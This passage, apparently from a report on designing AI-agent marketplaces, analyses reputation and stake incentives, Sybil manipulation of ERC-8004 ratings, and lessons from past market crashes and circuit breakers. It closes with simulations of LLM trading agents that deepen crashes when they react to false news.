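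If the intermediary described earlier used blind signatures, it could no longer release a principal's name after a ruling. This may be acceptable for $100 orders, since few victims would sue anyway, but for larger orders the intermediary should keep the link to the real name. In either case, it also has to stop one owner from collecting ten pseudonyms through ten companies.

### When a better reputation makes theft more attractive

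The seller above handles one order per period however good its record is. In practice a good record brings in more business, and with it more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues model both effects. An agent's reputation has two parts, its average score and the length of the record behind it, and together they determine how much money *v* customers entrust to it each period. The agent cheats when

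(*θ* − *s* − *f* + *as*)*v* − *K* + *βR* > *H*.

*θ* is the share of the money that the agent can steal, *f* is its honest fee per dollar, and *s* is the stake it loses per dollar if it cheats. *a* is the cost per period of tying up a dollar of stake, and *K* is the direct cost of starting again. *R* is the value of the agent's business under a new name, *β* is the discount factor, and *H* is the discounted value of carrying on honestly from the next period, minus the cost of doing good work now.

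A better reputation raises both *v* and *H*, so it can push the agent either way. Gatta and colleagues solve the case in which each trade changes the reputation only slightly. Without stakes, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation when

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*).

Suppose an agent earns a 6% fee, could steal 70% of what it handles, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Starting again under a new name costs $50, and that name attracts only $10 of business per period.

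| Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $180 | $165.40 |
| $600 | $360 | $375.40 |

The agent stays honest until its reputation brings in more than about $446 per period, and then it steals. The dataset seller, by contrast, keeps $40 of every $100 as profit, so more business makes it more honest. The danger is greatest for agents that handle large sums for small fees. The currency agent that earned $2 for converting $1,000 could steal the whole sum, and its temptation to do so would grow with its reputation unless its discount factor was at least 0.998.

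Stakes can change this if they grow with the money entrusted. If the agent in the table stakes 10% of what it handles, at a cost of 3% of the stake per period, stealing pays only above about $1,500. Once the stake exceeds about 14%, a better reputation makes honesty relatively more attractive. These figures assume that a cheat always loses its stake. If the evaluator misses some bad work, the stake must be larger, as the earlier stake formula shows.

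Higher stakes also have drawbacks. If tying up a dollar costs more than 1 − *β* per period, raising the stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the case Gatta and colleagues solve, this added temptation never turns an honest agent into a cheat, as long as the cost per dollar staked is below the fee. But honest agents put less effort into their work when stakes are higher, because each additional customer is worth less to them. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

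In their simulations, cheating was also generally profitable in fewer cases when a cheat had to start again with no record than when it kept its name with a lower score. Adding one rating of zero to a thousand ratings of 100 lowers the average to 99.9, which few customers would notice. An operator that has confirmed a seller's fraud should therefore cancel the seller's whole record instead of adding one bad rating.

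The model has not been tested on market data. It also assumes that ratings reflect what agents did, which is mostly untrue in the largest open rating system for agents.

### Ratings under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 has a reputation registry alongside its identity registry. Any wallet can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, and the reviewer does not need to have bought anything. A rating consists of a number, up to two tags chosen by the reviewer, and an optional link to evidence. The registry has no official score, so readers choose which reviewers and tags to average. The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and leaves others to build filters.

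Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
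| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live service, but the count includes any service listed in a valid file, so the share with a working service may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file.

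The ratings are also hard to compare, because reviewers use the same field for different things. Some entered marks out of 5, others marks out of 100, and hundreds of entries on Base record revenue. Even a single tag can mix scales. Ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher.

A plain average of such numbers is easy to move, since the registry accepts values up to 10 to the power of 38. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick but not the manipulation. An attacker who wants to lift an average from *m* to *t* over *n* existing ratings needs

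*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

ratings of 100. For ten ratings that average 80, ten more would raise the average to 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and for the median agent on each blockchain a single rating of 100 was enough to reach 90.

Posting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. Among agents there with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70. That is about 259 times the cost of a rating, but still very little to steal. Xiong and colleagues did not try to determine whether false ratings had cost anyone money.

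### How reviewers were flagged

Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it. If several reviewers' wallets had the same first funder, on one blockchain or across several, the researchers flagged all of those reviewers as a possible coordinated group.

As with the linked x402 wallets, a common source of funds may only mean that one company serves many customers. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain comes from only 76 reviewers. The method can also miss fakes, because it excludes wallets whose first funds came from a smart contract.

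The reviewers' behaviour adds to the evidence of coordination from their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funding source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one party used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 then made no further transactions. These look like automated campaigns, although the exact Sybil percentages are uncertain.

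Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged reviewers may have been giving agents low ratings to harm them, or using a different scale.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard, none of which they have tested:

- a common test of whether an agent is live, with inactive agents hidden from searches;
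- a fixed unit and range for each tag, and one standard tag for an overall rating;
- a median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence;
- a link from every rating to a payment or a completed task, or at least a label on ratings without one;
- a cost of rating that rises with the rating's influence, such as a stake;
- a default filter that groups reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, and stops owners from rating themselves through other wallets.

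Fixed units and the live test would take little effort and remove much unintentional confusion. A limit on ratings per reviewer would also help, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. But a median is reliable only when most ratings are genuine. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base, so the median there would mostly reflect their ratings.

The filter by source of funds would become much less effective once cheats knew about it, because they could fund each wallet through a different route. A limit per principal would be harder to evade, but only a market that gives each principal one pseudonym can apply it.

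### Ratings tied to payments

Requiring proof of payment seems like the most natural fix. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers may have paid without including proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for the payments themselves. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a dollar stablecoin in the way x402 requires.

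Even a genuine payment may not show whom the reviewer paid. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited a deposit into the same shared escrow contract. The deposit does not identify the job, so an outsider cannot match it to the agent being rated. An operator that runs its own escrow can solve this by issuing one right to rate for each completed order.

A seller can still buy from itself. Ling and colleagues' fee estimates for x402 come to about a quarter of a cent per payment, and a rating on Base costs about the same. A seller could therefore send the same $100 back and forth a thousand times and collect a thousand "verified" ratings for about $5. Weighting ratings by payment size would not help, because the seller gets the money back each time.

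A false sale costs the seller only the part of the payment that does not come back to it. If the operator keeps 1% of every sale, 50 false sales of $100 cost the seller $50. That is too little to deter cheating if the resulting record lets the seller take five orders at once and keep the $500 without delivering. The operator should therefore limit the money a seller can hold based on the fees it paid to build its record.

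Honest buyers also need to be willing to complain. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative ratings, apparently because they feared getting one in return. An operator can prevent such retaliation by publishing both sides' ratings at the same time.

### AgentValve's limit on exposure

A market can also tolerate some false records by limiting how much money depends on them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system built on a network of trust between agents. Each link has a capacity in money, such as "A trusts B with $10". A buyer can pay a seller only if links with enough spare capacity connect them, directly or through other agents.

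The payment goes straight to the seller, but the system reserves the capacity that supported it. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved capacity, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid. If the buyer reports a failure, the system permanently removes the capacity. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the system releases the capacity without increasing the buyer's direct trust.

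Suppose honest agents have two links of $10 each to a group of cheats. The cheats may create 10,000 identities that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer must cross one of those two links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit and confirm it in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, which set limits by the number of good ratings or by reported payment volume, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities.

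New sellers must get their first link from agents that the system assumes to be honest. A seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount in capacity, so a cheat that pays $20 to enter can at first steal only $20. This is a version of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, and it also excludes poor sellers. Someone also has to choose the trusted agents, so a nominally open market has a kind of gatekeeper.

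The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not the total over time. If a buyer discovers that a dataset is false only after the deadline, the capacity is already free again and the cheats can take another $20. Longer deadlines reduce this risk but tie up capacity that honest sellers need. Good conduct also increases capacity, so a seller that fills five $100 orders well gains $500 of direct trust and can then take $500 at once. A market that used AgentValve would therefore still need a ceiling on each seller's capacity to limit this danger, which Gatta and colleagues describe.

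Malicious buyers can do damage too, by using up the trust between honest agents with false complaints. AgentValve limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the buyers have paid honest sellers. Buyers can also reserve capacity and leave it idle until the deadline, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

The greatest practical obstacle is that the network has to exist first. Zhang and colleagues built one from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each. No more than 50 went through, and 44 were impossible by any route. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and six outgoing links each, all payments went through at the most generous settings. Even a payment over a single direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a $100 order but too much for a 32-cent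 web request.

### A record for the $100 order

An operator that knows its principals can get much of this protection without a trust network by limiting how much unverified money each principal may hold. It can also build the record from what happens in escrow, which already shows whether the seller delivered on time, whether the evaluator approved the work, and who won any dispute. Nobody has to write a review, and a spiteful buyer has less room to distort the record.

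Escrow and reputation also lower each other's costs. Suppose an evaluator catches half of all junk and never rejects good work. A cheating seller then collects $50 on average instead of $100, and loses its name half the time. If new names go through one unprofitable period, cheating once is worth $392 and staying honest is worth $400, so one period is enough to deter cheating. The market without escrow needed two, so the cost to an honest newcomer falls from $76 to $40.

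This works only if the newcomer's first order gets a stricter check. At a price of $60, the evaluator has to catch at least 63% of junk on that order, or a cheat would gain by submitting junk from the start. Human reviewers are expensive, so an operator that can afford them for only some orders should start with each seller's first order.

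## How automated markets have crashed and which rules followed

In the worst crashes of automated share trading, nearly all traders honored their contracts. Escrow, stakes and reputation would not have prevented these crashes, because the damage came from many orders moving a shared price.

Most shares, futures and tokens trade through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose buyers have offered $100 each for 10 units of a token, $99 for another 20 and $95 for another 30. A program that sells 40 units at any price gets $98.25 per unit on average and lowers the best remaining offer from $100 to $95, a drop called the order's price impact. A liquid market can absorb large orders with little impact, but its liquidity depends on offers that traders can withdraw at any moment. If the buyers at $99 withdraw first, the same sale brings $96.25 per unit on average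 and uses up every offer on the list.

### October 1987 and market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. Many pension funds used portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling stock index futures as prices fell, so each fall led to more selling. The futures became cheaper than the shares they represented. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to the stock exchange. No automatic rule halted trading, which continued until the usual close. The next morning the Federal Reserve promised to keep the financial system supplied with cash.

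A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that shares, index futures and options were in effect one market, and recommended trading halts that covered all of them together. The case for such halts does not depend on what started the selling in October 1987. Portfolio insurance was probably not the only cause, because share prices fell around the world that month, including in countries where few investors used it.

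US exchanges adopted such halts in October 1988. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points, but when the halts first took effect, in October 1997, the Dow was down only about 4.5%. The exchanges later switched to percentage thresholds. Today, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. An operator that sets thresholds in dollars or numbers of orders will have the same problem if its market grows.

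### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US share and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, and offers to buy the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

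At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. They then began trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in that time, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

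The selling program responded to this activity by selling more, as if the market could absorb it. For example, if 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass those 900 around five times, they add 4,500 to the volume, and the program sells another 405. By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's offers to buy the E-mini remained, and its price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

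At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only place where the E-mini trades, paused trading in it for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard starts when waiting orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range, then six index points, or about half a percent. Traders could add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. Trading then reopened with an auction, which matches the accumulated orders at a single price. Prices steadied and soon began to recover. The large seller's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising, so its orders alone could not keep the market down once buyers had returned.

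The fall had already spread from futures to individual shares, because arbitrageurs were buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Many firms that normally quote prices use programs that stop when prices move too far, so staff can check for faulty data or dangerous losses. Some of these firms came back with worse prices, and many left the market entirely. Each firm's pause was sensible, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers.

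Orders to sell at any price then reached stub quotes, placeholder offers that firms posted far from the market price to meet a duty to quote continuously. Some shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The market-wide trading halts never took effect because the first one then required a 10% fall in the Dow.

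### The dispute over the cause

The official report attributes the crash to the large sale in an already nervous market, made worse by automated programs reacting to one another. Kirilenko and colleagues focused on the fast traders and found that the relationship between price changes and the holdings of the 16 most active trading firms or accounts was the same during the crash as on the three days before.

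The fast traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. In this account, the fast traders could not absorb the sale because they were too small, not because they panicked.

In an earlier version, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) were more critical of fast traders, concluding that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response to the selling. The official report and this research are not independent, because the regulators based part of their account on a preliminary version of the paper, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

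The fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume. That is a weak defence, since a sale can be a small share of a day's trading and still exceed what buyers will take in 20 minutes. The data firm Nanex raised a better objection, that the company's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest instead that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash.

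In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. But according to the CFTC, he switched his program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, so at most he helped weaken the market beforehand. The evidence that buy orders disappeared is much stronger than the case against any one seller. Monitoring how much selling a market can absorb is therefore safer for its operator than relying on identifying the culprit.

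### Cancelling erroneous trades

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, this cancelled any sale at $16 or less. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the total as 20,761 trades in 326 securities.

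Nobody knew the 60% cut-off in advance. Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) records that the way the exchanges chose it added to the confusion. Uncertainty about cancellation can drive buyers away. Suppose a firm buys the $40 share at $15 and resells it at $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it no longer has, and buying a replacement at $40 costs it $10 more than it received. During the crash, some firms cited this risk as a reason to stop trading.

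The regulators therefore had the exchanges fix the cut-offs beforehand. The main ones in the 2010 proposals were:

| Event | Trades to cancel |
|---|---|
| A pause in one share priced at $25 or less | At least 10% from the price that triggered the pause |
| A pause in one share priced from $25 to $50 | At least 5% away |
| A pause in one share priced above $50 | At least 3% away |
| Sudden moves in 20 or more securities within five minutes | At least 30% from the reference price |

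The first three come from Investment Executive, and the last from FINRA's proposal in the Federal Register (2010). The wide 30% margin for large events lets more trades stand when prices are moving across the market and nobody can be sure which are wrong. In November 2010 the SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

Cancellation undoes a bad trade after it has happened. The first rule meant to prevent bad trades, introduced in June 2010, paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five minutes. But the trade that triggered the pause still went through, even if it resulted from a typing error. Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved as a pilot in May 2012, blocks such trades.

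1. A central system averages the share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price, say $100.
2. It sets a band around that price. For shares in large companies the band is normally 5% either way, so here it runs from $95 to $105. For most smaller companies it is 10%, and for very cheap shares it is wider.
3. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band. Trading inside it continues.
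4. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take up the offers at that price, or sellers to withdraw them.
5. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

The same steps apply in reverse at $105. Because the reference price moves with the market, a share can gradually lose 20% over an hour without triggering a pause. The rule is meant to stop sudden price gaps, not to hold up prices.

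The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the price bands, although the committee that runs the plan was preparing new ones for overnight trading. That finding comes from markets where people and conventional algorithms do most of the trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, set off simulated crashes by showing AI agents a fake headline, and the trading pause did not start in any of 300 runs.

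### Knight Capital and checks before an order leaves

A price band does little against a program that trades at reasonable prices but far too often. On 1 August 2012, such a program cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function had used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened, the setting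 activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. The trades also affected outsiders, because Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 of the stocks while their prices moved by over 10%.

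The account where these positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. At the average pace of that morning, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second, so only software could have enforced the limit. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the faulty system. Its staff tried removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those too.

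The SEC had adopted a rule against this, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010, and it was already in force. The rule requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is out of range, if it looks like a duplicate, or if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset limit on credit or capital. Knight's chief executive had signed a certification under the rule five months before the loss. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million.

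Knight's price check kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders and would not have caught repeated orders at normal prices anyway. Knight had no check comparing the orders entering the servers with those leaving them, which would have shown the error almost immediately. Such a check has to run at the last point before the market, because Knight's other controls all came earlier in the chain.

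A kill switch is the fallback when these checks fail. It blocks a firm's new orders and usually cancels those still waiting. An exchange can also operate one, which helps when the firm's own staff are confused about the cause. But a kill switch doesn't reverse trades already made. The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

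### When pauses made funds harder to price

By 2015 US markets had price bands, pre-trade checks and fixed rules for cancelling trades. On 24 August that year, the price bands contributed to the disorder. Share prices had fallen sharply in China, and US investors rushed to sell at the opening. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, E-mini S&P 500 futures reached their overnight limit of 5% below the previous close and were paused from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% down and was 7.8% down by 9:35.

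SPY is an exchange-traded fund, which holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Trading firms keep such a fund's price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so they need to know what the basket is worth. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened trading through a partly manual process, and by 9:35 trading there had begun in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Shares in the others were trading elsewhere, but at less reliable prices. Trading firms offered to buy or sell far less than usual, and for exchange-traded products, offers near the current price fell by more than 90%.

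InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. A pause in one security removed a price that traders needed to value others. Some respondents later told the SEC that the pauses had prevented many erroneous trades, but that five minutes was too short, so some securities reopened and paused again almost at once.

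Missing prices do not fully explain the volatility. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no trading pause, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports another explanation from SEC staff, that orders to sell at any price added to the pressure.

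The market-wide halt did not trigger, partly because the S&P 500 index included out-of-date prices. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, so it still used Friday's closing prices for NYSE companies that had not opened. The published index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, while SPY fell 7.8%. A halt might not have helped, but the episode shows that a threshold needs up-to-date data to work reliably.

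NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed longer trading pauses when buy and sell orders were still badly out of balance. Since 2017, the exchange that lists a stock has extended the pause and widened the range of possible reopening prices in steps until the orders can match. Other exchanges have had to wait for it to reopen trading in the stock.

### Crypto liquidations without a common halt

The US rules work because every exchange has to follow them. Crypto exchanges have no equivalent rules, and when prices crashed on 10 October 2025, there was no trading halt across all of them. The figures for this crash come from exchanges and data firms rather than an official inquiry, so they are less certain than those for the earlier crashes.

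The crash began after Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders held positions much larger than their deposits. A trader with a $1,000 deposit, for instance, might hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures, so a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit. The exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point so that the exchange doesn't lose money. Each such sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price towards the level at which the next trader's position is sold. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours.

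Exchanges that valued deposits using only their own prices made the crash worse. On Binance, the largest exchange, the dollar-linked token USDe fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had deposited USDe appeared to have lost a third of their collateral, and Binance's software liquidated some of them. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens. Some exchanges also forcibly closed profitable positions because losing traders' deposits could not cover the gains.

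The crash slowed as the most leveraged positions were closed and buyers returned at lower prices, not because of a halt. If a single exchange had paused, its customers would have been unable to sell or reduce their positions while prices kept falling elsewhere. Exchanges therefore have little reason to halt alone, and the Brady report argued for common rules on the same grounds. The CME did not have this problem in 2010 because the E-mini traded nowhere else.

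### Lessons for markets in services

Most of these rules can apply with few changes where agents trade identical things, such as tokens or hours of standard computing. Price bands are much less suitable for cleaned datasets, because each one is different. Suppose 100 datasets sell for $100 each in one hour. In the next hour, 50 sell for $100 each and 50 smaller ones sell for $60 each. The average price has dropped 20%, although no seller has cut its price and the market is working normally.

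Knight's failure is the most useful case for services, because the check Knight lacked did not need a market price. A cap on each payment would let an agent order the same $95 dataset 50 times, but a program that compares the number of orders with the number of tasks would stop the second order. Whoever sends the order onward should run this check, after the order has passed through the AI model and any other software that could duplicate it.

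Trading volume is as misleading a measure of demand for services as it was for futures. If ten agents pass on the same labelling job, the market records ten sales, but only one job needs doing. An agent that treats these sales as demand may buy labelling capacity that nobody wants, much as the selling program in 2010 treated the fast traders' activity as demand. Completed deliveries to buyers outside the chain of resellers are a better measure of demand.

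The danger of simultaneous withdrawal also applies to markets among AI agents. If labelling agents that share a model all refuse a type of data until a person has checked it, dataset sellers have no labellers and cannot quote a price, even though their own market is open. A halt in one service can therefore disrupt another that depends on it, as happened with the funds in 2015.

Trades in services are harder to cancel than trades in shares. An exchange can undo a share trade by returning the shares and the money, but a buyer cannot give back what it has learned from a dataset, and the seller may already have paid $40 for labelling. A market in services should therefore hold suspicious orders before work starts, because afterwards it can correct the price but can rarely undo the trade. Participants also have to accept any such rule beforehand, as *Quoine v B2C2* showed.

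Pausing a market for agents' work also does more harm than pausing futures trading. The five-second pause did futures traders very little harm, and buyers were ready to return. A labelling job that stops for a day may miss its deadline, and a longer pause won't bring back customers who have found another supplier.

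## Designing halts and loss limits for agents

Stock exchanges wrote their crash rules after accidents, but designers of agent markets have to rely on simulations and on evidence of how halts have affected human traders. Wang and Saxena simulated a market for one stock with up to 800 agents and tested several ways of stopping the agents.

### How three models traded

The first step was to measure how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model faced 108 situations three times. In each one, it held 300 shares of a large US company, saw the recent prices and its own profit or loss, and chose to buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

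| Model | Sells after the report | Without the report |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 77% of cases | Does not trade |
| DeepSeek | 100% | Sells after sharp falls if it is already losing money (89% of cases after a 6% fall) |
| Gemini | 100% | Often buys after a fall if it has just bought, but sometimes sells if it is losing money |

A model that sold on the report sold all or nearly all of its shares in a single order. The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three always sold on the false press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna nearly always held its shares after a false tweet that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013, usually because the tweet was unconfirmed. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. The name probably allowed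 Gemini to recognise the old hoax, which would not help it detect a new one.

### What 400 agents did to the price

Each simulated agent held 300 shares and copied the measured decisions of one model. It decided once every four minutes, because a widely used trading agent takes that long, and the agents decided at different moments. The stock was worth $100 throughout. Whenever it traded below that, other investors bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

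The market then suffered one of three shocks: the false report, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes that imitated the 2010 flash crash. Wang and Saxena tested three controls of their own, along with Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that US exchanges use:

- a rule that an agent may act on news only if a second source confirms it;
- hard limits, which cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position;
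- a halt outside the AI model, in which ordinary software freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall.

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that copied DeepSeek.

| | False report | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
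| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt outside the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The false report did as much damage with the other two models. But Luna's agents did not deepen the falls caused by the two large sales, because they do not react to prices, and Gemini's agents increased the largest fall only from 9.2% to 10.8%.

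The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sold, but their selling moved the price almost four times as far. The program sold 200 shares a second, and other investors would buy at that rate once the price was $2.50 too low. The agents sold nearly everything within about four minutes, or roughly 470 shares a second. Even if their orders had arrived evenly, the price would have had to fall by about $6 to attract enough buyers. The orders arrived in bunches while the market was thinning, which probably explains the rest of the fall.

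Faster agents would make this worse. When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash deepened from 9.2% to 35.9%. Spreading the orders out helps, but less when there are more agents. With decision cycles that varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a fall of at least 5% after the false report in 13% of runs, and 600 agents did so in 97%.

Crashing a deeper market takes more agents, but 1,500 were enough to crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, although they would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way.

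### Why the exchange pause did not start

In 300 runs with the false report, the exchange pause never started. Its price band follows the average price over the past five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the band fell with the price. If a price slides evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band, 5% below that, is $91.96, just under the $92 price.

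Trading paused about twice per run in the largest crash, but the agents still deepened the fall. Their orders queued during each pause, so the selling could continue when trading resumed.

The halt outside the model responds to the price change over the past minute, so a slide of a few minutes is enough to trigger it. It also doesn't have to wait for the model, which takes four minutes to make a decision. Just as important, it stops only the agents, so other investors can keep buying until the price recovers. In a market where nearly every participant is an agent, the same halt would stop the buyers too.

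Requiring a second source prevents the crash only if the check works. When the false report got past the check for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. It never crashed when the halt and the hard limits were also in place.

### Loss limits that stop an agent and loss limits that sell

A stop-loss order sells a position once the price reaches a set level. It protects one investor in a large market but is dangerous when hundreds of agents use it. Wang and Saxena replaced the limit that stops an agent after a 3% loss with an order to sell after the same loss. The price then lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

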